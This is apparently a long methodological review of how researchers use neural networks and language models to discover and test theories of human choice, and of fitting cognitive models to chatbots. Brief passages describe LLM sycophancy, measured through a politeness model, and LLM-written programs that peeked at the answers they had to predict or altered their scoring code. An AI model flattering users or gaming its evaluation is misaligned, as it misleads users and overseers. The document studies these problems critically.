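1. Start with take-the-best, equal weighting or weighted additive, written as a short Python function with one free parameter.
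2. Fit the parameter to each participant's choices.
3. For every choice, compare the log-probabilities that Centaur and the theory gave to what the person did. Select the choices where Centaur's is higher by at least 0.05.
4. Send the function and the selected choices to Qwen3-32B, and ask for an improved function without any commentary.
5. Replace the old function with the new one and go back to step 2. Stop after five rounds.

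A difference of 0.05 means Centaur gave the actual choice a probability about 5% higher in relative terms, such as 73.6% instead of 70%. The threshold is low, so Qwen3 receives many small misses as well as serious ones.

The selection is also one-sided. Unlike a smoothed residual, ASMR's comparison depends on what a particular person happened to choose. Suppose 70% of people choose a product, the theory correctly predicts 70%, and Centaur wrongly predicts 80%. Whenever someone chooses that product, Centaur's log-probability is higher by 0.13, and the choice is listed as a failure of the theory. The other 30% of choices, which the theory predicts much better than Centaur does, are not listed. Qwen3 would then be asked to correct a theory that was right. Averaging the difference over all answers to the same problem would avoid this. Binz and colleagues suggest that harder tasks may require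 showing the language model some of the theory's successes too.

Even so, the method improved the theories quickly. Ten runs from each starting point produced thirty theories, which had an average AIC of 80.72 after five rounds. The best scored 71.73, slightly better than Centaur's 72.5 and nearly identical to the score of the theory revised by hand.

One of the best theories works like weighted additive but can give extra weight to the most reliable expert. In the example above, weighted additive selects product B because the two less reliable experts have a combined weight of 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, against 0.9 for the best expert. If the best expert's weight rises by more than 0.4, product A wins. With no extra weight the theory is the same as weighted additive, and with enough it follows the best expert whenever that expert favours one product, as take-the-best does. Several of the discovered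 theories had this feature. Binz and colleagues cite a 2018 paper that had already connected the two strategies in this way, so the idea may have come from Qwen3's training data.

### The best of thirty runs

The score of 71.73 belongs to the best of thirty theories, and the published method doesn't set aside any participants for a final test. Qwen3 revised the theories using the same participants' choices that later determined the theories' scores. The AIC penalises a theory for each fitted parameter, but not for a search through many possible formulas. Some of the thirty theories could therefore score well because they fit these particular participants.

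The scores also probably come from fewer than ten people, because Binz and colleagues held out 10% of each experiment's participants from Centaur's training and this experiment had fewer than a hundred.

Choosing the best run may not have inflated the score by much. If 17.05 is the standard deviation of the scores across the thirty runs, a symmetrical spread would typically put the best run about 35 points below the average. It was only 9 points below, so most runs probably ended close to 72 and a few did badly. Reusing the participants is the bigger problem, because it could have improved the scores of all thirty runs.

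The result supports the claim that ASMR can find a theory that fits these participants about as well as Centaur predicts them, but not the claim that the theory surpasses Centaur. The gap of 0.77 amounts to a 0.4% relative increase in the probability of each choice, and the theory's parameters were fitted to each person's choices while Centaur's were not. Binz and colleagues also say that the discovered theories reach the noise ceiling, but Centaur's score is only an estimate of that ceiling. They could settle whether the theory surpasses Centaur by revising the theories on some participants, picking the best run, and scoring it once on others.

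### Searching without a reference network

Other researchers have a language model write theories, which they test directly on people's choices. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, adapted FunSearch, a tool in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, using the best ones from each round in the next. They used it to model how three species learn from rewards, and the resulting programs predicted behaviour better than the best existing theories.

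Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, give a language model the task instructions, some participants' data and a template for writing theories as programs. Their method, GeCCo, fits each proposed theory and gives the language model feedback on how well the theory predicted the data. GeCCo's theories matched or beat the best ones from the literature in decision-making, learning, planning and working memory.

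Both methods work without anything like Centaur, so it is unclear what Centaur adds. According to Binz and colleagues, their best theory only matched GeCCo's on the product task. They didn't test a version of ASMR that sends Qwen3 the theory's largest raw errors instead, and without that comparison there is no evidence that the reference network helped. The argument for smoothed residuals suggests that the network should help most when the raw data are noisy, and a small experiment with simple formulas may not show the benefit.

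Another way to use a network is to train it on behaviour and then look for short equations that reproduce what it learned, as SPICE does (*Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations*). *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) notes that this method relies less on a language model's priors but can express fewer kinds of theory.

### Testing discovered theories on new people

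*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system, AutoCog, that also runs the experiments. It starts with two theories. Language models design experiments for which the two theories predict different results, recruit participants online, decide which theory did worse, and rewrite that one.

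On the product task, five AutoCog cycles with 250 participants produced a theory that raises each expert's reliability to a power. A power of 0 gives equal weighting, a power of 1 gives weighted additive, and a large power gives something close to take-the-best. On the older data that Binz and colleagues used, which were not part of AutoCog's search, the theory's predicted shares were typically off by 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for weighted additive. This result supports the claim that people differ in how much they favour the more reliable experts, and it is better evidence for it than ASMR's scores.

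When the experts gave numerical ratings instead of approvals, AutoCog found that an extra point mattered more at the low end of the scale. Jagadish and colleagues preregistered a test of this with new participants, who chose a one-point advantage at the low end over one at the high end 58% of the time. Another prediction was that moving all the ratings up the scale would weaken people's preferences, but they fell by only 2.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

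In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) later ran AutoCog with Centaur in place of the participants. The two theories it found were typically off by 14 and 18 points on ten experiments with real people. Take-the-best was off by 33 points and equal counting by 40, but both are easy to beat because they ignore the size of the differences between ratings. The theories AutoCog had developed from those same ten experiments are a more informative comparison, and they were off by 13 points.

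The study is a partial reply to Centaur's critics. Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator used this way has to get right only the differences that separate the competing theories. They expect it to work less well as the theories become more similar or the experiments move further from Centaur's training data. Their test was a single run under favourable conditions. Psych-101, the dataset Centaur was trained on, contains the version of the task with approvals, and the trials were independent and gave no feedback.

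### Can people still understand the programs?

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) calls theories written as code "inherently interpretable". Anyone who can program can follow each step, but the program may not describe a way people could actually make choices.

A search that rewards only accuracy can favour programs that break the rules of the task. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, found programs that looked up a participant's choice before predicting it. Others drew random numbers, so the same input gave different predictions. Their search method, DisCo, has a Validator that rejects such programs and a Cleaner that removes redundant parameters. They scored theories by the Bayesian information criterion, which resembles the AIC but usually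 penalises parameters more. Lower scores are better. In a planning task, with a simple learning theory as the starting point, the full method averaged 221. The average improved to 199 without the Validator and to 158 without either component, with large differences between runs.

In a comparison of GeCCo and DisCo, GeCCo's final program passed all the checks in only three of five runs on each of three tasks, while DisCo's always passed. Some of GeCCo's programs used the responses they were supposed to predict, and others gave probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. This happened partly because GeCCo lets the language model change the code that calculates the score, while DisCo keeps that code fixed.

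Even a valid program can have parameters that mean little on their own. One theory that AutoCog found with Centaur has six parameters, including one that pulls the experts' weights towards equality and another that raises the weights to a power, which can have the same effect. If two experts have reliabilities of 90% and 60%, their weights start at 0.6 and 0.4. Moving the weights halfway to equality gives 0.55 and 0.45, and so does raising them to a power of about 0.5 and rescaling. With only these two experts, no number of choices could show which adjustment a person was making.

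Different programs can also explain nearly the same behaviour in different ways. In one of DisCo's tasks, people chose among three options, and the best one changed every 15 trials. Under the standard theory, people differ in how strongly they react to good and bad outcomes. In DisCo's best program, they differ instead in how quickly they forget the value of options they haven't chosen lately. If that is right, the longer people have ignored an option, the longer they should take to return to it. A new experiment could test this prediction.

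## When does a theory that fits well still mislead?

Two theories can predict nearly the same choices but describe the people making them differently, so a good fit does not show that a theory describes those people correctly. The theory may instead describe how researchers collected one dataset. Its parameters may have values that no amount of data could determine. The search may have missed a better theory, or the theory may match the network only on the kinds of problem that researchers tried.

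### Students and online workers

*Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* (TU Darmstadt, 2024) compares neural networks trained on two sets of choices between gambles. The competition data, CPC15, came from 446 students at two Israeli universities and covered 150 problems. The other set, choices13k, came from online workers.

The network pretrained on BEAST's predictions and then trained on the students' choices was typically off by 7 percentage points on new problems from the laboratory and by 17 on the online workers' choices. Networks trained on the online choices also did much worse on the students' choices, although they had learned from far more problems. A random forest, which is a simpler algorithm, transferred better than these networks. Every type of model the researchers tried did best on the dataset it was trained on, which is the usual sign of dataset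 bias.

Few problems appear in both datasets, so the researchers ran both networks on the online problems and looked for patterns in the gaps between the networks' predictions. The gaps were largest when one gamble was much better than the other. The difference in expected value between the gambles alone accounted for 42% of the variation in the gaps.

Dominated gambles were a clear case. The researchers used a broad definition, in which one gamble dominates another if it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, and more likely for some amounts. For example, gamble A below dominates gamble B:

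| Chance of winning | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| at least $12 | 100% | 100% |
| at least $14 | 95% | 90% |
| at least $90 | 90% | 90% |
| $96 | 90% | 85% |

On nearly all problems of this kind, the students chose the better gamble between 84% and 100% of the time. Among the online workers, the range was 62% to 97%. Part of the wider range is sampling noise, because about 16 people answered each online problem, compared with about 90 students for each laboratory problem. But a network smooths out sampling noise, and the network trained on the online choices never predicted an extreme share of choices.

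The researchers suspected that the online workers were choosing more randomly. To test this, they took the laboratory network's predictions and added two kinds of noise. They assumed that some people guess, and they shrank the log-odds of everyone else's choices towards zero. The best fit to the online data had 27.6% of people guessing and multiplied the log-odds by 0.62:

P = 0.276 × 0.5 + 0.724 × (the network's prediction, with its log-odds multiplied by 0.62)

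If the laboratory network predicts 95%, shrinking the log-odds lowers the prediction to 86%, and adding the guessers lowers it to 76%. These two parameters reduced the squared error on the online choices (multiplied by 100) from 2.69 to 1.49, more than half of the way to the error of a network trained on the online data. On the students' choices, the same change increased the error by about 1.

Two parameters can't overfit thousands of problems, so the improvement is real, but it doesn't establish that 27.6% of the workers were guessing. The laboratory network was trained on few problems and had to extrapolate to the online ones, and moving an overconfident model's predictions towards 50% reduces its squared error whatever the reason for its mistakes. The lower shares on dominated gambles are better evidence of noisier choices, because they come from people's answers and don't depend on the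 laboratory network.

### What this does to the mixture of theories

Peterson and colleagues built the mixture of theories from the online choices. The model predicts the same learned probability for every dominated gamble, and that value is probably wrong for people who choose more carefully.

Guessing can also look like a context effect. Suppose attentive people choose gamble A over B 95% of the time, and B over C 95% of the time. If each gamble has its own value, they should choose A over C 99.7% of the time. With 27.6% of participants guessing, the observed shares would be 83%, 83% and 86%. But a softmax model that gives each gamble one value and fits the two 83% shares would predict 96% for A over C. A context-dependent network can learn the 86%, so it would predict better even though nobody's values depended on the context.

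Some of the advantage that Peterson and colleagues attribute to context could therefore come from guessing, but probably not all of it. Guessers split evenly between the gambles, so they don't change which one the majority prefers, yet the context-dependent network also correctly predicted the majority's choice more often.

The main findings held in a second dataset of 1,000 problems, whose participants came from Prolific, a different online marketplace, so the results don't depend on the workers of one website. But these participants were still online, and the Darmstadt researchers leave open whether the mixture of theories would transfer to the laboratory. They also don't treat the laboratory as the standard, citing research in which laboratory participants often failed to follow instructions and online workers did better on a similar test of attention.

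### Parameters that can stand in for each other

Some parameters remain uncertain even with perfect data. With a parameter β for how consistently people choose, the softmax rule for two options is

log-odds of A over B = β × (v(A) − v(B))

Doubling every utility and halving β leaves all predictions unchanged, so choices can't determine both. The same problem affects a power function such as x^0.88, even though it has no free multiplier, because changing the unit of money also rescales the utilities. Recording payoffs in cents instead of dollars multiplies each utility by 100^0.88, or about 58, so the β of 0.48 used earlier becomes 0.008 for the same behaviour.

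The exponent affects β as well. The difference in utility between $50 and $100 is 26.3 with an exponent of 0.88 but only 2.9 with an exponent of 0.5. Someone with the lower exponent needs a β nine times as high to choose between those sums as consistently. Comparing the two people's β values is therefore a poor way to tell which of them is more consistent. *The case of muddled units in temporal discounting* describes the same mistake in models of how people value delayed rewards. The mistake creates an artificial correlation between parameters and can invalidate comparisons between people or studies.

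One solution, used in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), is to fix the utilities of the worst and best outcomes, for example at 0 and 1. β is then the log-odds of choosing the best outcome over the worst, so a β of 3 always means a 95% chance of choosing the best. But if β is near zero, choices are close to random whatever the utilities are, so the theory's other parameters can hardly be estimated from the data.

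Loss aversion is harder to separate from consistency. In prospect theory, the value of a loss is −λ(−x)^α, where λ is the extra weight on losses. If every outcome of gamble A is a loss, λ appears in every term and can be taken outside the sum:

v(A) = −λ × D(A), where D(A) = Σ w(p_i)(−x_i)^α

The log-odds of choosing A over B are then

β × λ × (D(B) − D(A))

The choices depend only on the product of β and λ. A λ of 2.25 with a β of 0.48 gives the same product, 1.08, as a λ of 1 with a β of 1.08. The other parameters in the table come from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 theory.

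| Predicted share choosing | λ = 2.25, β = 0.48 | λ = 1, β = 1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| An 80% chance of losing $45 over a certain loss of $30 | 72% | 72% |
| An 80% chance of winning $45 over a certain $30 | 22% | 5% |
| A coin flip that wins $30 or loses $20 over nothing | 6% | 90% |

If every gamble has only losses, researchers can't tell a strongly loss-averse chooser from one who isn't loss-averse at all. Adding gambles with only gains helps if β, the consistency of choice, is the same for gains and losses, because researchers can then estimate it from the gains. But people may think harder when they could lose money. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) points out that when all trials share one β, the estimate of loss aversion, λ, also reflects how consistently people choose among losses compared with gains. To separate the two, researchers need gambles that mix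 gains and losses.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, avoid the problem by dropping λ and estimating separate βs for gains and losses, both of which the data can determine. They use the ratio of the two as a stand-in for loss aversion, but a high ratio could equally result from more consistent choices among losses.

Even a parameter that is identifiable in principle can be hard to estimate. Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne, in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, warn that strong correlations between parameters make them harder to interpret. According to *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, some parameter values in prospect theory are easier to recover than others, and the difficulty depends on the design of the experiment. This problem is easier to fix for networks than for people, because a researcher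 can give a network as many mixed gambles as the estimate requires.

But networks have a similar problem. Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, note that many networks can fit the same choices equally well but imply different things about the people who made them. They cite a study of transport choices whose results varied between training runs. Some networks predicted that people would be more likely to choose an option when its price rose. Others implied that travellers placed a negative or infinite value on their time. A theory that fits one such network well could still be describing an accident of training. Han and colleagues addressed this by building constraints into the network, such as a rule that a higher price can't make an option more attractive.

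### When a readable theory is too hard to find

A researcher may also settle for a theory that fits well because the right one is too hard to find. Reichman and colleagues base this argument on the distinction in learning theory between proper and improper methods. A proper method has to return a rule of a chosen form, such as expected utility, while an improper method can return anything that predicts well, such as a large neural network. Explanation usually needs a proper method because the chosen form makes the rule readable.

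Their main example is a rule called a 0-1 halfspace. In the case of the car buyer from the first section, the buyer takes a car if

a_1 z_1 + a_2 z_2 + ... + a_d z_d ≥ b

Here z_i is 1 if the car has feature i and 0 if it doesn't, and a_i is 1 if the buyer cares about that feature and 0 otherwise. As noted there, suitable weights are easy to find if they can be any numbers, but finding them is NP-hard if each must be 0 or 1.

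A model's weights can predict every choice correctly and still give a misleading picture of the rule behind those choices. Suppose a buyer takes any car that has at least two of three features: electric, cheap and white. The buyer doesn't care about a sunroof. Weights of 0.7, 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3 for the four features, with a threshold of 1.03, give the right decision for all 16 possible cars. But someone reading the weights might think that being electric matters more than being white and that a sunroof matters a little. Rounding the weights to 0 or 1 would wrongly drop "white". With four features, anyone can try all 16 possible sets of 0-or-1 weights, but with 50 features there are more than a quadrillion.

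Reichman and colleagues conclude that an accurate predictor may be easy to find even when a readable equivalent is not. They note that deciding whether any rule of a limited size fits a dataset is NP-hard, and that it is also hard to verify simple properties of a network, such as whether raising a gamble's payoff ever makes the network less likely to choose it. *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2024) confirms that for some classes of rules, proper learning, where the output must be a rule from the class, is NP-hard even though efficient improper methods exist.

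These results apply to the hardest cases, and real problems are often easier. Doctors estimate risks with scores that add up a few whole-number points. *FasterRisk* (2022) notes that finding the best such score is also NP-hard, but the method in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015) produced short, accurate scores within minutes. Another method, in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), also provides a certificate that the score is the best possible. *FasterRisk* adds that the earlier exact methods were slow and scaled poorly, so the difficulty does appear in larger problems. Some theories of choice avoid this difficulty. For example, exponential discounting, a standard theory of how people value delayed payments, has an efficient learning method, as Reichman and colleagues note.

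Researchers can also question a network, which is a large advantage over working from a fixed set of decisions. If a network follows a 0-1 rule exactly, a simple procedure finds it:

1. Start with a car that has none of the features, and add them one at a time until the network takes the car. The last feature added must count.
2. Remove each of the other features in turn. If the network now rejects the car, that feature counts.
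3. Replace the last feature with each of those not yet tried. If the network still takes the car, the replacement counts.

With 50 features, this takes fewer than 100 questions. Similarly, *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) shows how to extract a simple weighted rule from any accurate black box in polynomial time, under one model of noisy labels. The rule's weights can be any numbers, so this result doesn't remove the obstacle for 0-1 rules.

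The procedure involves querying the network about strange cars, such as one with almost no attractive features. A network trained on ordinary cars may predict real decisions very well and still give wrong outputs for these. The barrier that Reichman and colleagues describe remains for networks that follow the rule only on familiar inputs.

### Agreement that ends outside the test

A surrogate model, which is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one, can match the complex model's predictions closely and still mislead about real outcomes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then trained a linear model to copy it. The copy accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in real costs. A linear model fitted directly to the costs accounted for 78%, and the network for 87%.

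The copy had the same form as the direct model but did worse because it learned from the network's predictions, including their errors. The loss might have been smaller with a better-trained network, but the result supports the earlier advice to estimate a theory's parameters from people's choices when the aim is to explain people.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on house prices in middle-income areas. In the poorest tenth of areas, the linear copy's fidelity fell from about 0.65 to 0.29, a drop that fidelity on familiar data didn't predict. In the richest tenth, fidelity stayed at about 0.65 even though the network had become unreliable and now predicted prices less well than the copy did.

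In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem when they simplified the internal calculations of a network that had learned to match opening and closing brackets. A simplified version with only four dimensions in one part of the calculation made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, it often differed from the original, which remained almost perfect. Another simplification did slightly better than the original on more deeply nested brackets. A simple model can therefore make a network look either less or more capable than it is.

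Two models can also give similar answers that depend on different parts of the input. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. It measured each model's log-odds of answering yes, then how much they changed when one sentence at a time was removed from the passage. For the median pair of models, one model's log-odds accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. The corresponding figure for the changes was 45%.

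Much of the agreement on answers arose because both models were often right. For one pair, the shared variation was 66% over all questions, but when the questions were split by correct answer, it was 42% in one group and 35% in the other. Similarly, a theory and a network can agree on many problems because one gamble is obviously better, and we learn little from those problems about how either one trades off payoffs against probabilities.

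Predicting how the network responds to a change is a stricter test than matching its answers. *Position* (2026) recommends changes that keep the proposed mechanism but break possible shortcuts. For example, if a theory holds that a network responds to a gamble's payoffs and probabilities, a researcher could change the order of the gambles. The network should still prefer the same gamble.

Even a theory that passes such tests might not describe the network's internal calculations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a simpler model used to explain a network can contain features the network lacks. It recommends interchange interventions, in which researchers copy part of a network's internal state from one problem into another and check whether the output changes as the theory predicts. For example, if part of a network holds the decision weight for a payoff, copying that part's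 state from a problem with a 20% chance of the payoff into one with an 80% chance should make the network respond as if the chance were 20%.

However, looking inside a network doesn't guarantee a better explanation. Chlenski and colleagues also compared attention patterns, which show how much a model draws on each part of the text. The patterns were very similar across the open models but barely predicted which sentences affected the answers.

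### Would a general-purpose method do better?

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is a popular way to explain a network's predictions without using a theory of choice. It divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Each input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could become known.

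Suppose a network multiplies a payoff by its probability. The payoff averages $50, the probability averages 50%, and the two are independent, so the average prediction is 25. For a 75% chance of $80, the network predicts 60. Accounting for the payoff before the probability raises the prediction by 15, from 25 to 40, while accounting for it after the probability raises the prediction by 22.5, from 37.5 to 60. SHAP averages these two increases, so it attributes 18.75 of the 35-point difference to the payoff and the other 16.25 to the probability. Both attributions are correct, but they don't show that the network multiplies.

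The Darmstadt researchers applied SHAP to the disagreements between their laboratory and online networks to see whether it would rediscover the psychological features that helped explain the disagreements, such as whether one gamble dominates the other. SHAP gave the most weight to the basic payoffs and probabilities. Linear regressions on the SHAP values explained between 14% and 54% of the variation in each psychological feature. By contrast, adding the psychological features and simple summaries, such as the difference in expected value, to a regression on the basic inputs halved its error in predicting the disagreements.

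The comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP, which can only divide a prediction among the inputs it receives. A non-linear method might also have recovered more. If dominance had been an input, SHAP could have shown how much it mattered, but someone would first have had to think of dominance, an idea that came from decades of research on choice.

### Checks before trusting a fitted theory

These problems call for different checks, and most of them need no new participants.

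1. Before fitting the theory, simulate choices from known parameter values on the planned problems. Fit the theory to the simulated choices, and change the problems if it doesn't recover those values.
2. Start the fitting from many different parameter values, as Ge and colleagues did with twenty starting points. Keep every solution that fits about as well as the best one, and interpret only what they have in common.
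3. Train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, and fit the theory to each.
4. For a claim about people, test the theory on participants recruited in another way. Give it and its rivals a parameter for guessing, so that none of them wins only by imitating noise.
5. For a claim about the network, change one part of a problem at a time and compare the theory's response with the network's. Include unfamiliar problems, and report fidelity separately for close and obvious choices.
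6. For a claim about how the network calculates its answers, intervene on its internal state. Without that evidence, it is safer to do as Ge and colleagues do and treat the fitted parameters as a compact summary of behaviour.

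## What happens when cognitive models are fitted to language models?

Several research groups have given language models choices that psychologists designed for people, then fitted theories of human choice to the answers. A chatbot makes choices when prompted, and a researcher can fit a theory to them much as they would to a person's. It isn't a neural predictor of choice, though, because its developers train it to write good replies, not to predict what people will pick.

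### A theory of polite speech

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a theory of tact that Erica Yoon and colleagues developed for people in 2020. In each story, someone has, for example, baked a cake or written a poem, and asks another person for their opinion of it. The second person's private opinion is a rating from one to five stars. They then pick one of eight phrases, made up of four descriptive words, such as "amazing", and their negations.

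The theory assumes that the speaker has three goals:

- To inform. A phrase scores well if the listener can work out the true rating from it.
- To please. A phrase scores well if it leads the listener to expect a high rating.
- To appear a certain way. A phrase scores well if it gives the listener the impression of the speaker that the speaker wants to give.

The value of a phrase is a weighted sum:

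v = ω_inf × log P(true rating | phrase) + ω_soc × (expected rating | phrase) + ω_pre × log P(φ | phrase)

The three weights add up to 1. The number φ describes the impression the speaker wants to give, from 0 (someone who cares only about kindness) to 1 (someone who cares only about informing). A softmax rule turns the values into choice probabilities, and its parameter α sets how consistently the speaker picks the best phrase.

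Suppose a cake deserves one star and the listener takes every phrase literally. "Terrible" fits only a one-star cake, so the listener learns the true rating (a log probability of 0) but expects a rating of 1. "Not amazing" fits any cake below five stars, so the listener gives the true rating a probability of one in four (a log probability of −1.39) but expects a rating of 2.5. A speaker who puts weight φ on informing and 1 − φ on pleasing prefers "not amazing" whenever φ is below 0.52.

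A more sophisticated listener knows this and uses the phrase to infer both the rating and the speaker's φ. If they hear "not amazing", they may guess that the cake was bad and the speaker was being kind. The third goal is to influence this guess.

To fit the theory, Murthy and colleagues first asked each language model whether each phrase was true of each rating. They then recorded how often the model picked each phrase in 13 stories with varying names, and estimated the values of φ, α and the three weights that best fit those choices.

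### Instructions, reasoning and flattery

In Yoon's original experiment, people were told to be informative, kind or both. Those told to be both tended to describe bad work with indirect phrases such as "not amazing". The estimated φ was 0.49 for people trying to be informative, 0.37 for those trying to be kind and 0.36 for those trying to be both. The weight on appearances, ω_pre, was 0.62, 0.44 and 0.54 respectively.

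The same instructions affected the language models much more than they affected people. The models' φ rose sharply when the prompt asked for informative feedback and fell sharply when it asked for kindness. Asking for kindness also raised the models' weight on appearances, whereas people's weight was lowest in that condition.

The sizes of these numbers are harder to compare. The human experiment used a scale of zero to three hearts, and each heart or star counts as one unit of social value in the theory, so the same weight means different things on the two scales. The human version of the theory also included a small penalty for longer phrases, which Murthy and colleagues left out because a language model only had to pick a letter.

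They also compared models with and without reasoning, which is text a model generates to work through a problem before answering. Without any instruction about goals, models had a φ 0.228 higher with a low reasoning budget than with none, and 0.211 higher with a medium one. By comparison, the instruction to be informative instead of kind raised people's φ by 0.12.

However, the comparison was between different models. Those without reasoning were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and those with reasoning were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. Other differences between these models could also have contributed to the 0.228. Comparing low and medium reasoning budgets in the same model is cleaner, and that difference was not significant.

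The study also proposes a signature of sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth. A sycophantic speaker would have a low φ, a high weight on appearances, and low weights on informing and pleasing, so it would try to look kind without much concern for the listener's knowledge or feelings. All three model families moved towards this pattern when the prompt described an assistant that "wants to make someone feel good, rather than give informative feedback".

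This is weak evidence that the signature detects sycophancy, because the prompt asked for flattery and the worrying cases are models that flatter without being asked. And because the weights add up to 1, a high weight on appearances leaves little for the other two weights, so the four parts of the signature aren't independent findings. Murthy and colleagues suggest testing it on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

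### Eight training runs

Murthy and colleagues also tracked the weights during training. They did eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), two preference datasets and two training methods. The UltraFeedback dataset emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF emphasises harmlessness. The training methods were PPO, which uses scores from a reward model, and DPO, which adjusts the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

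The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on informing, and HH-RLHF to a higher weight on pleasing, as expected from their contents. But the starting model mattered more. Qwen kept a higher weight on informing and a lower weight on appearances than Llama, whatever the training data and method.

The design probably exaggerates this result. All four PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, whose training data included parts of both datasets. Changing the dataset in those runs changed the prompts and example responses but not the source of the reward. Training also lasted only one pass through the data. Finally, the starting versions of Qwen and Llama had already gone through instruction tuning, so the lasting differences between them may not come from their original training on text.

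None of these weights describes a reward model. Murthy and colleagues present their method as a way to study the reward functions that models learn, but they fitted the theory to the choices of trained language models. Those choices depend on the starting model, the example responses, the reward and the length of training. If Llama still cares about appearances after training, the reward model may favour that, or it may have had too little influence to change it. They could have had ArmoRM score the eight phrases and fitted the theory to its scores, which would have tested the reward model itself. (Other researchers have found that reward models also inherit values from their starting models, as the next section describes.)

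### Does the politeness theory fit?

The fitted theory had an average squared error of 0.03 on held-out choices from the commercial models, compared with 0.06 for the same theory with random parameters. If these errors are averages over the eight phrases, the fitted theory's estimate of a phrase's probability was typically off by 17 percentage points, and the random version's by 24.

The difference is statistically clear, but random parameters are a weak baseline. The random values of α averaged 2, while the fitted values averaged between 3.5 and 6.2 for the three families. Some of the improvement could come from predicting more consistent choices rather than from the weights that the study interprets. A comparison with a simpler theory, such as one without the goal of appearing a certain way, would be a harder test. The check also didn't cover the eight training runs, so the fit there is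 less certain.

### Prospect theory on 35 pairs of gambles

More groups have tried prospect theory. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models 35 pairs of gambles from an earlier economic experiment and asked for a choice on each pair 256 times. To get intuitive answers, they turned reasoning off or told the model not to calculate expected values.

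For a fit to count as reliable, the theory's average error had to be at most 20 percentage points and its McFadden R² at least 0.10. This R² is 0 for a theory that does no better than random guessing and 1 for a perfect one.

| Language model | Loss aversion (λ) | Average error (points) | R² | Reliable fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 33.2 | 0.092 | No |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 15.5 | 0.132 | Yes |
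| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 4.7 | 0.116 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.91 | 25.7 | 0.067 | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 16.1 | 0.225 | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.00 | 11.5 | 0.206 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | 13.4 | 0.225 | Yes |

The theory doesn't fit Qwen2.5-14B's choices, so the model's estimated loss aversion (λ = 1.91) means very little, even though it is the closest of any model's to the 2.63 estimated for people in the original experiment.

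However, a low R² doesn't always mean that the theory fits poorly. If a language model split its choices 70 to 30 on every problem, even a perfect theory would have an R² of only 0.12. This is probably why Qwen2.5-7B has a low R² despite having the smallest average error in the table.

Even when a cognitive model fits well, its parameters can be misleading. Qwen2.5-7B's λ of 0.01, which would mean that losses hardly affect its choices, is at the edge of the search range. This usually means that the data don't determine the parameter. GPT-5-mini's value of exactly 4.00 appears to be at a limit too. The study's softmax rule also has no parameter for consistency, so a low exponent may indicate random choice instead of caution.

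Wang and colleagues then replaced the numerical probabilities with expressions such as "highly likely". They had first matched each expression to a number for each model, by finding the probability at which the model was equally likely to choose the verbal or the numerical option. Even with the meanings matched, the estimates of loss aversion and probability weighting shifted considerably. A λ measured with numbers may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model would choose when a user describes the risks in words.

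### Two opposite readings of the same behaviour

Ge and colleagues tested 20 language models and 360 people. They replaced λ with separate consistency parameters for gains and losses. The language models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational. Reasoning models mostly maximised expected value, and prospect theory fitted them almost perfectly, with a correlation between predicted and actual choice rates of 1.00 for GPT-5.1 and 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1. It fitted conversational models less well, with a correlation of only 0.55 for GPT-4.1.

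The near-perfect fits are less impressive than they look. The model was tested on three pairs of gambles, each with a gain version and a loss version. The theory's predictions don't depend on the order of the options or the wording of the prompt, so its four parameters only had to account for six distinct problems.

With so few problems, different parameters can describe nearly the same choices. The choices of two small reasoning models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, correlated at 0.98 or higher, and the theory fitted both with a correlation of 1.00. Yet the exponent on money was 0.85 for Qwen, suggesting risk aversion, and 1.33 for Olmo, suggesting risk seeking.

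The human estimates were no more stable. With the usual version of prospect theory, people's exponent was 0.04, which would make $100 worth only 1.2 times as much as $1. With separate consistency parameters, it was 0.87, which would make $100 worth 55 times as much. The two versions fitted about equally well.

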